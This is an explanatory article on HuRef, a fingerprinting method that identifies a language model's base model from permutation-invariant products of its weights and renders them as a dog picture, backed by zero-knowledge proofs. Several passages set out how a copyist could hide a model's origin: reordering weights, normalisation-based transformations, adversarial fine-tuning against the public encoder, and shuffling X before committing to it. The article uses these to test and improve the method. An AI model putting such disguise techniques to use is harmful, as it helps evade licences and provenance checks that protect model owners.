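# HuRef: identifying the base model of a large language model from an image fingerprint of its weights

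## The problem of identifying a base model, and why the direction of the weights helps

HuRef, short for "human-readable fingerprint", is a method for identifying the pretrained language model that a developer used to build another one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *HuRef* to protect the copyright of large language models. The method uses a model's internal numbers to compute quantities that later training hardly alters, then turns these quantities into a picture of a dog, so that models with a common origin yield similar pictures. The paper's eight authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Boyi Zeng is the first author and Zhouhan Lin is the corresponding author. They posted the paper on 8 December 2023, published it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 and last revised it in January 2025. The first version, by Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), had four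 authors and lacked the cryptographic proof later added to the method.

The problem arises when a developer says it trained a newly released model from scratch, but others suspect that it took an existing model, trained it a little further and renamed it. Even if they are right, the two models' weights will differ, because further training changes them, and the models' answers may differ too.

A 2024 case shows what proof can look like without a method like HuRef. A Stanford student team released Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. As TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) recounts, social media users noticed that its structure and code closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese firm ModelBest, with some variables renamed. ModelBest then confirmed that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters from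 the Warring States period and made the same mistakes on them as ModelBest's own model. The researchers behind MiniCPM had spent months scanning and annotating those characters by hand and never published the data. Two of the students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" and apologised, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*.

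ModelBest was lucky to have a private dataset that worked as a trap. A 2025 dispute was not resolved that way. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that an entity called HonestAGI claimed Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE showed "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and that a day later Huawei denied copying it. Zhang (2025) reports that the claim rested on a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights, and on a leftover Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. A correlation of 0.927 means little without measurements of what related and unrelated models normally score. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later fingerprinting paper with the same first and corresponding authors as HuRef, cites both disputes as the reason a reliable test is needed.

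Identifying a model's base matters mainly because of licences. Many developers publish their models under terms that forbid commercial use or require users to apply for permission, and an owner can hardly enforce such terms without showing that a product contains the owner's model. Provenance can also matter for other reasons. In January 2026 the South Korean company Upstage had to defend its model Solar Open 100B against a claim that it derived from a Chinese model, while the company was competing in a national project to develop independent foundation models. Digital Today notes that one of the project's five teams was about to face elimination.

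### Weights, fingerprints and access

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. The model turns text into vectors and multiplies them by these matrices, layer after layer, to get probabilities for the next word. A developer makes a base model by pretraining, which starts from random weights and adjusts them on a huge body of text until the model predicts the next word well. Others can make offspring models from it by fine-tuning (shorter training on examples of the behaviour they want) or by continued pretraining on a large body of new text, for example in another language.

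An owner who wants to recognise a model later can plant a watermark in it, for instance by training it to give a set answer to a secret prompt. This takes extra training, may reduce the model's quality and has to be done before release. A fingerprint is a feature that ordinary training leaves behind, so an investigator can read it from models already in circulation. HuRef is a fingerprint computed from the weights. Access to a model's weights is called white-box access. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to a commercial model, meaning they see only its outputs or whatever its owner chooses to publish.

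### The direction of the weights

HuRef starts from a white-box comparison, the parameter cosine similarity (PCS). Take every weight matrix of a model, along with its biases (constants that a layer adds), write out the entries in a fixed order and join them into one long vector. For a seven-billion-weight model the vector has seven billion entries. If **a** and **b** are the vectors of two models, then

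PCS = 100 × (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching entries and |**a**| is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A PCS of 100 means that they point the same way and a PCS of 0 that they stand at right angles. The entries have to match up one to one, so the two models need the same shape.

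Zeng, Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea in their conference slides with six-entry vectors. LLaMA, a base model from Meta, has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Its offspring Alpaca has (0.99, 0.01, 0.98, −0.02, 1.03, 0.01), and the independent OpenLLaMA has (0.01, 1, 0, 0.99, −0.01, −1). The formula gives 99.97 for LLaMA and Alpaca, and 0 for LLaMA and OpenLLaMA.

With billions of entries scattered evenly around zero, a high cosine is practically impossible by coincidence. Two random vectors of this kind with n entries have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.001 per cent for seven billion entries. The condition about zero was central to the Solar dispute. KoreaTechDesk reports that the accuser, the head of the startup Sionic AI, had pointed to a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the LayerNorm parameters of Solar and those of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer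 Zhipu AI. LayerNorm parameters are scaling factors that make up a tiny share of all the weights. Nearly all of them are positive in any model, so the vectors point in similar directions whatever their origin. Sionic AI withdrew the inference in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM on the same measure. When the analysts subtracted each vector's mean, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for a model that did descend from GLM. PCS is much less prone to this error because it uses all the weights, most of which are spread on both sides of zero.

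In their first test, Zeng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, with ten models derived from it and four that Meta or other teams had pretrained separately.

| Model | Relation to LLaMA-7B | PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | fine-tuning on instructions | 99.91 |
| MedAlpaca | fine-tuning on medical data | 99.90 |
| WizardLM | fine-tuning on complex instructions | 99.89 |
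| Alpaca-LoRA | fine-tuning through small add-on matrices | 99.87 |
| Koala | fine-tuning on dialogues from the web | 99.82 |
| Vicuna | fine-tuning on about 125,000 user conversations | 99.80 |
| Baize | fine-tuning on 100,000 ChatGPT dialogues | 99.73 |
| MiniGPT-4 | extension to images, with 5 million image–text pairs | 99.70 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | continued pretraining in Chinese | 99.68 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | continued pretraining and fine-tuning in Chinese | 99.52 |
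| LLaMA-2 | independent | 1.51 |
| OpenLLaMA | independent | 1.16 |
| Baichuan | independent | 0.83 |
| InternLM | independent | 0.28 |

Measured by angle, the offspring's weights lie within 6 degrees of LLaMA-7B's, while the independent models' weights are more than 89 degrees away. All four independent models share LLaMA-7B's architecture, and one of them, LLaMA-2, also comes from Meta, so neither a shared architecture nor a shared developer is enough to produce a high score. The independent models do score above chance, perhaps because of parameters like the LayerNorm factors, but this excess is very small compared with the 98-point gap between them and the offspring.

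The test is narrower than it appears from the table. All the offspring models descend from the same base model. The heaviest further training was the continued pretraining used for the two Chinese models. Zeng and colleagues report in the first version of the paper that it used 20 gigabytes of text, which is little for pretraining.

### Why separate runs end in different directions

Pretraining begins from random weights, and the directions of two random sets of weights are almost at right angles. To test whether training on the same text brings them closer together, Zeng and colleagues trained four small GPT-NeoX models, with 350 million weights each, on part of the Pile, a public text collection. The runs used the same architecture, data batches and training settings, and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

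The finished models scored between 2.08 and 2.40 against one another. These scores measure the similarity of HuRef's invariant terms, which are products of weight matrices that stay the same when someone reorders the weights. They are more informative than PCS values here because the invariant terms would have matched if the four runs had found the same solution with its parts in a different order. Two companies that train the same design on the same data should therefore produce distinguishable models if they start from different random weights. The experiment does not show what happens when two developers start from the same weights and train on different data.

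Another run with the same design followed one model through 360,000 training steps, saving a copy, or checkpoint, every 50,000. The direction changed most between steps 10,000 and 60,000, where the cosine similarity of the two checkpoints was only 56.23. The similarity rose to 84.65 for the next pair and then more and more slowly to 94.25 for the last. HuRef concludes that the direction settles as pretraining goes on, and expects the effect to be stronger in larger models with longer training. That would explain why fine-tuning, which comes after the large movements, barely turns the vector. However, 94.25 still corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, several times wider than any in the LLaMA test. The small model's direction was still changing, though more slowly, and the offspring in the table probably score high as much because their further training was short as because of any fixed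 property of the base.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The authors' case for using the direction of the weights as an identifier has two premises:

1. Sufficiency: if the weights of two models point in nearly the same direction, the models share a base.
2. Necessity: if a model descends from a base and keeps the base's abilities, its weights still point in nearly the base's direction.

If both hold, a high PCS shows descent and a low PCS rules it out. The low scores of the independent models, together with the seed experiment, are good evidence for sufficiency. The high scores of the offspring are only weak evidence for necessity, because the makers of Alpaca and Vicuna, unlike someone who copies a model and denies it, had no reason to disguise where their models came from.

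Zeng and colleagues therefore tried to turn a model's weight vector away from its base's. They repeated the instruction fine-tuning that turns LLaMA-7B into Alpaca, but added a penalty to the training objective, equal to the absolute value of the cosine between the new weights and the base's. They then scored the model on eight standard multiple-choice tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

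| Model | PCS with LLaMA-7B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 100 | 61.36 |
| Alpaca, normal fine-tuning | 99.91 | 62.54 |
| Alpaca with penalty | 97.13 | 40.25 |
| Alpaca with penalty | 87.21 | 33.38 |
| Alpaca with penalty | 80.23 | 33.24 |
| Alpaca with penalty | 77.56 | 33.52 |

Random guessing on these eight tests would average about 34, so by a PCS of 87.21 the model was doing no better than chance. Much of the loss came earlier. At a PCS of 97.13, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from 41.13 to 23.13, below the 25 expected from guessing, though it kept some of its ability on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

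The authors infer that it is "fairly hard" for a model to keep its base's performance without staying close to it in direction. They showed only that one method of moving away, applied to one base model, ruins the result. The penalty turns the weight vector away from the base's direction without regard to what the weights do. A more careful copyist might train for longer, or add a term that holds the model's answers fixed while the weights move, but the authors tested neither. Their checkpoint experiment also suggests that distance alone does not cause the damage. During ordinary pretraining, the small GPT-NeoX model's similarity to an earlier checkpoint fell to 94.25, lower than the 97.13 at which the penalised Alpaca had lost most of its ability, and nothing in the paper indicates that the small model broke down in the process.

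Good weights exist in other directions, since OpenLLaMA has them at a PCS of 1.16. But reaching them by training from scratch takes as much computation as training any new model, and the result is no longer a copy. Necessity is therefore best read as the claim that a copyist who wants to leave the base's direction must either give up some of the model's ability or spend the computation to retrain it.

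Comparing the direction of the weights still fails, because someone can change that direction without changing the model's output. Each layer computes intermediate values, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Suppose a toy network has one input x and two hidden units, and its output is f(2x) − 2f(x) for some fixed function f. The input weights are 2 and 1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the full weight vector is (2, 1, 1, −2). Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the vector to (1, 2, −2, 1), but the output is −2f(x) + f(2x), the same as before for every x. The PCS (the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors) is 0.

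A short script can shuffle the thousands of hidden units in every layer of a real model without any training. The copy behaves exactly like the original and has the same architecture, but its PCS with the original can fall to almost zero. A low PCS therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't derived from another. PCS also requires both parties to share their weights, which many companies refuse to do. Zeng and colleagues kept the idea that training preserves the direction of the weights, but looked for quantities that reordering doesn't change.

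## Three rearrangements of the weights and the terms that cancel them

Almost all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers with the same structure. Zeng and colleagues wrote out what one layer computes and looked for ways to change the weights without changing the result.

The model first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a row of numbers called its embedding. A layer then receives a matrix H with one row per token and processes it in two steps. The first is attention, which lets tokens draw information from one another:

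attention output = softmax( H W_Q (H W_K)ᵀ / √d ) H W_V W_O

The superscript ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. W_Q turns each token's row into a query, and W_K turns it into a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The layer divides these scores by √d, where d is the width of the rows, and the softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer uses the shares to mix the rows of H W_V, and W_O maps the mixture back to the embedding dimensions.

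The second step, the feed-forward network, treats each token separately:

feed-forward output = σ(H W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

Here W_1 and the biases b_1 compute the hidden units, σ is a fixed function applied to each unit separately, and W_2 and b_2 map the units back to the embedding dimensions. The layer adds the output of each step to that step's input. These residual connections keep the embedding dimensions in the same order from the first layer to the last. A matrix E then turns each row into scores for the next token.

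These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the rows before each step, and rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent word order. Both affect which changes to the weights are possible.

### The three rearrangements

Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Someone can therefore pick any invertible matrix C, replace W_Q with W_Q C and W_K with W_K C⁻ᵀ (the transposed inverse), and get the same product:

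(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

W_V and W_O can be rearranged in the same way, by multiplying W_V on the right by a second matrix C_2 and W_O on the left by C_2⁻¹. The HuRef paper's first formula for this rearrangement multiplies W_K by C⁻¹ instead of C⁻ᵀ, which works only if C is symmetric. Its later formula for all the rearrangements together uses C⁻ᵀ, as does the restatement in *SELF*, another fingerprinting paper (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025).

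The second rearrangement reorders the feed-forward hidden units, as in the two-unit example above. It uses a permutation matrix P_F, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 elsewhere, to change W_1 to W_1 P_F, b_1 to b_1 P_F and W_2 to P_F⁻¹ W_2. P_F and P_F⁻¹ cancel even though σ is applied between W_1 and W_2, because σ applies the same function to every unit. An arbitrary invertible matrix would not work here.

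The third shuffles the embedding dimensions with a permutation matrix P. The residual connections carry the new order through the whole network, so every matrix that reads the rows needs P⁻¹ on its left and every matrix that writes to them needs P on its right. Someone can apply all three at once:

| Original | Rearranged |
|---|---|
| X (embeddings) | X P |
| W_Q | P⁻¹ W_Q C |
| W_K | P⁻¹ W_K C⁻ᵀ |
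| W_V | P⁻¹ W_V C_2 |
| W_O | C_2⁻¹ W_O P |
| W_1 | P⁻¹ W_1 P_F |
| W_2 | P_F⁻¹ W_2 P |

The biases become b_1 P_F and b_2 P, and E becomes P⁻¹ E.

### The invariant terms

Every added matrix in the table has an inverse elsewhere in it. Zeng and colleagues multiplied the weights in an order that brings each matrix next to its inverse, which gave them three invariant terms for each layer:

M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

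M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ

M_f = X W_1 W_2 Xᵀ

X now holds the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens, one per row. The entry of M_a in row i and column j is the raw attention score that token i would give token j if their embeddings went straight into that layer. In M_b, the same entry measures how far the layer's value and output matrices would push token i towards token j's embedding. M_f is the equivalent for the feed-forward matrices but leaves out σ, so the network never computes it. Models like LLaMA have three feed-forward matrices, called gate, up and down, instead of two. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, infer from the HuRef experiments that W_1 is the gate matrix and W_2 the down matrix.

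For M_a, the cancellation runs as follows, with a prime marking the rearranged version:

M_a′ = X′ W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ X′ᵀ

= (X P)(P⁻¹ W_Q C)(P⁻¹ W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ(X P)ᵀ

= X (P P⁻¹) W_Q (C C⁻¹) W_Kᵀ (P⁻ᵀ Pᵀ) Xᵀ

= X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ = M_a

For the other two:

M_b′ = X (P P⁻¹) W_V (C_2 C_2⁻¹) W_O (P Pᵀ) Xᵀ = M_b

M_f′ = X (P P⁻¹) W_1 (P_F P_F⁻¹) W_2 (P Pᵀ) Xᵀ = M_f

The last bracket in these two lines is P Pᵀ, which disappears because the transpose of a permutation matrix is also its inverse.

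A small example has two tokens and two embedding dimensions. P swaps the two dimensions, and C doubles the first column of W_Q and halves the first column of W_K. A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

| | Original | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 2; 0, 1) | (2, 1; 1, 0) |
| W_Q | (1, 0; 0, 2) | (0, 2; 2, 0) |
| W_K | (1, 1; 0, 1) | (0, 1; ½, 1) |
| W_Q W_Kᵀ | (1, 0; 2, 2) | (2, 2; 0, 1) |
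| X W_Q W_Kᵀ | (5, 4; 2, 2) | (4, 5; 2, 2) |
| M_a | (13, 4; 6, 2) | (13, 4; 6, 2) |

The new W_Q is zero wherever the old one is non-zero, so the cosine between them is 0. Someone comparing them directly would conclude that they are unrelated, but M_a is unchanged.

### Choosing the tokens and layers

HuRef builds X from 4,096 tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, which would make the terms very large and their size different between models. Using the whole vocabulary would also cause problems with offspring models, whose makers often add new tokens, for example for Chinese. To choose the tokens, Zeng and colleagues split a large standard collection of text with the model's own vocabulary and count how often each token occurs. They discard tokens that never occur, which is meant to remove the added ones, and keep the 4,096 rarest of the rest. Later training is likely to have changed rare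 tokens least, since they seldom appear in the training text. Zeng and colleagues supply a sorted token list with their code.

Each term is then a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, whatever the width of the model. HuRef uses only the last two layers, so that models of different depths give the same number of matrices, and reports that these layers are enough to tell models apart. With three terms per layer, the result is a 4,096 × 4,096 × 6 block of about 100 million numbers. Unlike PCS, the terms can therefore also be used to compare two models of different shapes.

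### What the authors measured

The invariant-term cosine similarity (ICS) is the cosine between two models' invariant terms, multiplied by 100. Zeng and colleagues calculated it for three groups of models.

| Comparison | Average ICS | Least favourable score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 offspring, each with its own base (seven bases) | 99.56 | 98.98 |
| LLaMA-7B and 13 offspring, every pair | 94.14 | 75.60 |
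| 28 separately trained models, every pair | 0.38 | 46.29 |

The first group is the easiest because it consists mostly of chat and instruction-following versions of base models. The LLaMA-7B family includes more heavily modified models. BiLLa, which was further pretrained in a new language, scores 82.56 against LLaMA-7B, the lowest of the 13 offspring. Beaver, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer), scores 99.97. The 13 offspring average 96.7 against LLaMA-7B, while the 94.14 average also includes comparisons between offspring.

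Unlike PCS, ICS resists rearrangement of the weights, but it drops further under the same training. Chinese-Alpaca has a PCS of 99.52 with LLaMA-7B and an ICS of 91.35, which correspond to angles of about 6 and 24 degrees. ICS likely drops further because each term multiplies four matrices, so a change in any of them affects the product. The rare tokens and last two layers may also have changed more than the weights as a whole.

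The score also reflects relationships within a family. Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca score 97.44 against each other, higher than either scores against LLaMA-7B, as expected if they share part of their Chinese training.

The 28 separately trained models range from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to Falcon-180B. Their pairwise scores average 0.38, but some are much higher. OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of a Meta model, score 46.29, and GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B score 18.06. These two of the 378 pairs account for almost half of the average. Negative scores, including −11.07 between Falcon-7B and Falcon-180B, lower it. The gap that matters for a verdict is therefore the one between 46.29 and BiLLa's 82.56, which is about 36 points, compared with 99 between the averages. The paper doesn't propose a cut-off or explain the OPT score.

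Both high-scoring pairs share a vocabulary, which may partly explain their scores. ICS compares the terms entry by entry, but models with different vocabularies can have different tokens in the same row of X. This mismatch may partly explain many of the near-zero scores, so pairs with the same vocabulary are the harder test for false positives. A shared vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, because the four GPT-NeoX models in the seed experiment scored only about 2 despite sharing their training text.

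Zeng and colleagues also tested ICS on 51 offspring models, assigning each to whichever of 18 base models gave the highest ICS. All 51 assignments were correct, while random guessing would get about three right. Thirteen of the 51 descend from LLaMA-7B, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The test shows that ICS ranks candidates well, but the true base was always among the 18. It therefore doesn't show whether an investigator could use ICS to recognize when none of the candidates is the base.

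### Do the three forms cover every possible change?

Zeng and colleagues state that their combined formula includes "all possible attacks" that keep both the architecture and the output. They give no proof.

The claim is close to correct for attention without position encoding. Real models split attention into several heads, each with its own smaller versions of the four matrices, and add up the results. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that, except in special cases, two sets of attention weights compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering the heads and inserting invertible matrices within each head. Reordering the heads doesn't affect ICS, because M_a and M_b are sums over the heads.

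Rotary position encoding reduces this freedom. It rotates the queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by angles that depend on the token's position. The score between two tokens then contains W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on how far apart they are. R now separates C from its inverse, so they cancel only if CR = RC. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that C can then only rotate each coordinate pair and scale it evenly. In a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free values in C falls from 16,384 to 128. The C in the worked example stretches only one coordinate of the pair, so it would change the output of a model with rotary encoding. W_V and W_O keep their full freedom because the rotation doesn't come between them.

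In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues also find that rotary encoding limits how someone can transform W_Q and W_K. This doesn't affect ICS, because M_a stays the same for every invertible C, including the few that rotary encoding still allows.

Normalisation is a further problem for the claim, because it permits changes that HuRef's list omits. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides each row by its typical size (the root mean square of its entries) and multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. HuRef allows only reordering of the embedding dimensions, but Zeng and colleagues prove in *AWM* that sign flips and overall scaling can also pass through RMSNorm if someone adjusts the learned factors and the other weights to match.

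Sign flips leave ICS exactly as it was. Let D be a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s, and replace P with P D in the derivation above. The cancellation needs only a matrix whose transpose is its inverse, and P D qualifies:

(P D)(P D)ᵀ = P D Dᵀ Pᵀ = P Pᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies. All three terms therefore stay the same.

Scaling takes a little more care. Suppose someone multiplies the embeddings by a number c. In the scheme that *AWM* describes, W_Q and W_K each shrink by the same factor, so the two copies of X contribute c² to M_a, the weights contribute 1/c², and M_a doesn't change. M_b and M_f each grow by c². A cosine ignores such a factor:

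(c² **m** · **n**) / (|c² **m**| |**n**|) = (**m** · **n**) / (|**m**| |**n**|)

where **m** and **n** are the entries of the same term in two models, written out as vectors. ICS is therefore unchanged if the investigator compares each term separately and averages the results. If the investigator joins all the terms into one vector before taking the cosine, scaling changes the balance between them. For example, if M_a accounts for half of the vector's squared length, c = 2 would lower a model's ICS with its own copy from 100 to about 86. The HuRef paper doesn't specify which calculation it uses, but comparing the terms separately avoids the problem.

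More seriously, Zhu and colleagues found that some output-preserving changes involving normalisation make all three terms of a LLaMA-2-7B copy differ from the original's about as much as an unrelated model's do. This conflicts with the view in *AWM* that general rotations of the embeddings cannot pass through RMSNorm. The *AWM* argument covers only the normalisation step, so it doesn't rule out changes that the surrounding weights compensate for.

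The claim to cover every change is therefore false as stated, and Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterises all such changes across the layers of a deep model. A high ICS is still strong evidence of common descent, since these changes can only hide a relationship that exists. But a low ICS doesn't rule out common descent if the developer had a reason to disguise the model.

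## From invariant terms to a dog picture and a proof

A developer that keeps its weights private could still compute the invariant terms and publish them, so that anyone could calculate an ICS. In *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) originally proposed releasing these terms together with the picture. Later versions of the paper drop the idea because the terms could reveal the model's size and the statistical distribution of its weights.

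On their slides, Zeng and colleagues give the example of the hidden size, or number of embedding dimensions. An outsider could work it out from the rank of a term, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. X has one column per embedding dimension, and a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. A model with 1,280 dimensions therefore gives terms of rank 1,280 at most, even though each term has 4,096 rows. The rank can't exceed 4,096 in models with more dimensions than that, so this leak mainly concerns smaller models.

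The formulas also allow a more serious leak. In a model with at most 4,096 dimensions, someone who knows X can usually undo the multiplications by X and Xᵀ in M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ and recover W_Q W_Kᵀ exactly. A private model's X is normally secret, but if the developer built on an open model, the private model's embeddings will be close to the public ones, especially for the rare tokens that HuRef uses.

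With HuRef, developers therefore publish only a picture of a dog. The fingerprinting model uses an encoder to shrink the terms to a short vector and an image generator to turn the vector into the picture. Both parts are public, and all developers have to use the same copy for their pictures to be comparable.

### From 100 million numbers to 512

The encoder is a convolutional network with four layers. Each layer slides 48 × 48 grids of weights across its input, four entries at a time, and outputs a weighted sum at each position, so each side of the output is a quarter as long as the input's. Mean pooling then averages each of the last layer's 512 output grids into one number.

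| Stage | Size of the result |
|---|---|
| Invariant terms | 4,096 × 4,096 × 6 |
| Layer 1 | 1,024 × 1,024 × 8 |
| Layer 2 | 256 × 256 × 64 |
| Layer 3 | 64 × 64 × 256 |
| Layer 4 | 16 × 16 × 512 |
| Mean pooling | 512 |

Zeng and colleagues trained the encoder without using any real language model. They drew random matrices P_1, P_2 and P_3 from a standard normal distribution and multiplied them in the same pattern as the invariant terms:

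M = P_1 P_2 P_3 P_1ᵀ

To make a similar partner M⁺, they added random noise to each of the three matrices before multiplying. To make a dissimilar partner M⁻, they drew three new matrices. Contrastive learning then adjusts the encoder until similar inputs give vectors that point the same way and dissimilar inputs give vectors at right angles. If **v**, **v**⁺ and **v**⁻ are the encoder's vectors for the three inputs, training reduces the loss

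L_C = |1 − cos(**v**, **v**⁺)| + |cos(**v**, **v**⁻)|

In the paper, this formula has the matrices in place of the vectors, but the diagram shows a comparison of vectors. The matrices are the encoder's inputs, so the encoder couldn't change the cosine between them.

The amount of noise determines how different two models can be before the encoder should separate them. HuRef sets it to 0.16. If this is the variance, as the paper's notation implies, M and M⁺ have a cosine of about 1/1.16² = 0.74, equivalent to an ICS of 74. If it is the standard deviation, the equivalent ICS is about 95. Dissimilar pairs have a cosine near zero, so the training examples lie at the two ends of the scale, with none in the middle, where the two OPT models' ICS falls. The training therefore doesn't determine how alike the dogs of such a pair should look.

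The image generator's input should be 512 numbers that look like a sample from a normal distribution. Zeng and colleagues trained the encoder to produce such numbers by pairing it with a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether a vector is a real random sample or came from the encoder. They trained the two networks in turn, ten steps at a time, and the encoder's loss includes a term for how easily the discriminator can detect its vectors. Training took two hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Their code also includes a simpler option that uses mean pooling instead of a trained encoder.

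### What similar pictures guarantee

The generator is StyleGAN2, pretrained on the dog photographs in AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces. Any generator would work, whatever it depicts, if it accepts normally distributed vectors and produces similar pictures from similar vectors. StyleGAN2 is trained with path length regularisation, which encourages this similarity by favouring small, even changes in the picture when the vector changes a little.

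LLaMA-7B's picture resembles a Croatian sheepdog. All 13 of its offspring models in the ICS tests get a sheepdog with much the same pose, coat, expression and background. The four small GPT-NeoX models that differ only in their random seed get clearly different dogs.

These results support the rule that similar terms give similar pictures, but that rule doesn't imply that similar pictures come from similar terms. The encoder keeps one number for about every 200,000 in the terms, so very different terms can produce nearly the same vector. Training makes this unlikely for random matrices, and the tests suggest that it is uncommon for real models, but neither rules it out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that StyleGAN2 occasionally draws similar dogs for unrelated models, or different dogs for closely related ones. The paper's limitations section mentions only that the method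 is restricted to transformers.

Because the encoder is public, a copyist could also try to cause a failure deliberately by fine-tuning the copied model with a penalty for producing a vector like the original's. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input often mislead image-recognition networks, and the encoder may have the same weakness. The penalty that ruined Alpaca acted on the direction of all the weights, whereas misleading the encoder may need much smaller changes.

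### How well people match the dogs

Zeng and colleagues tested the pictures on 72 college-educated people. Each person answered 51 questions, one for each offspring model in the earlier matching test. For each question, they saw the offspring's dog and picked the one that looked most like it from 18 dogs, one per base model. People chose correctly 94.74% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing.

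On the same 51 models, choosing the base with the highest ICS gave no errors. People looking at the dog pictures made about 193 errors in 3,672 answers, or 2.7 per person. HuRef doesn't break these errors down by question. They could be scattered mistakes, which a second viewer would correct, or they could come mostly from a few misleading pictures that would fool nearly everyone.

The choice of base models also made the test easier. The options never included both models from either of the two highest-scoring pairs of separately trained models. Of the 18 base models, 17 are in HuRef's table of separately trained models, and no pair among those 17 scores above 4.90. As in the ICS test, the true base was always one of the options.

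More base models would make the task harder. The following estimate is a rough inference, not a result from the paper. If each wrong dog has the same independent chance of looking closest, an accuracy of 94.74% with 17 wrong options implies that this chance is about 0.3%. Accuracy would then fall to about 73% with 100 base models and 20% with 500. It would fall less if some of the errors came from inattention.

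The 512-number vector should work much better than the dog picture for telling large numbers of models apart. If the vectors of unrelated models behave like independent random ones, the closest pair among 1,000 models would have a cosine of only about 0.2. If developers published the vector instead of the picture, a computer could compare models and apply a cut-off. This might reveal little more than the picture does, since people can often estimate an image generator's input from its output. Similarly, in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) propose publishing a hash of their own fingerprint, a short string of bits that stays mostly the same for similar vectors, with a cryptographic proof that the hash came from the model. They describe this part of their work as theoretical.

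HuRef acknowledges that the pictures lose some accuracy, so it proposes that the developer also publish an exact ICS, with a proof that it is correct.

### Proving that the picture is honest

Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't check the dog picture by recomputing it. A developer could publish a random dog picture, miscalculate it, or publish one model's picture while serving customers a different model. The 2023 version offered no technical solution and suggested that regulation might be needed to prevent fake invariant terms. The later versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

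The developer starts by publishing a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

cm = commit(model, X, t)

Here *model* stands for the weights, X for the embeddings of the chosen tokens and t for a secret random number. The commitment is hiding, meaning that cm reveals nothing about the weights. It is also binding, because finding different weights that fit the same cm is computationally infeasible. The developer can then publish up to three kinds of proof:

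| Proof | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| π1 | The developer knows weights, an X and a t that fit cm, the invariant terms come from those weights and that X, and the dog comes from those terms |
| π2 | The ICS between the private model and a named open model is correct |
| Inference proof | The committed weights produced a particular answer |

Anyone can check π1 using the commitment, the picture and the public fingerprinting model. This check detects dog pictures that were chosen at random or calculated incorrectly. Customers can detect the substitution of another model by asking for an inference proof, which shows that an answer came from the committed weights. A developer serving a different model couldn't provide one. Customers would have to be able to ask after receiving the answer, because otherwise the developer could use the committed model only when it knew it would have to provide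 a proof.

As written, π1 doesn't require X to contain the model's own embeddings for the prescribed tokens, and the developer commits to X separately from the weights. A dishonest developer could therefore shuffle the rows of X before committing to it and get a different dog picture, and the proof would still pass. An inference proof wouldn't expose this, because the model uses its real embeddings when it answers. Adding a condition that ties X to the model's embedding matrix and the token list would fix this.

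Even with that condition, π1 would show only that the dog picture was generated from the committed weights. If the developer has disguised a copied model with changes that the invariant terms don't cancel, or has trained it to distort the encoder's output, the picture will be misleading even though the proof is valid.

### What the proofs would cost

The November 2024 version of the paper gives no proof times or sizes. Zeng and colleagues report only the computation needed to train the encoder, extract and compare the terms, and run rival methods. Their code repository has commands for generating the dog pictures and computing PCS and ICS, but none for proofs. They rely on zkLLM, a separate system by Sun, Li and Zhang, for inference proofs.

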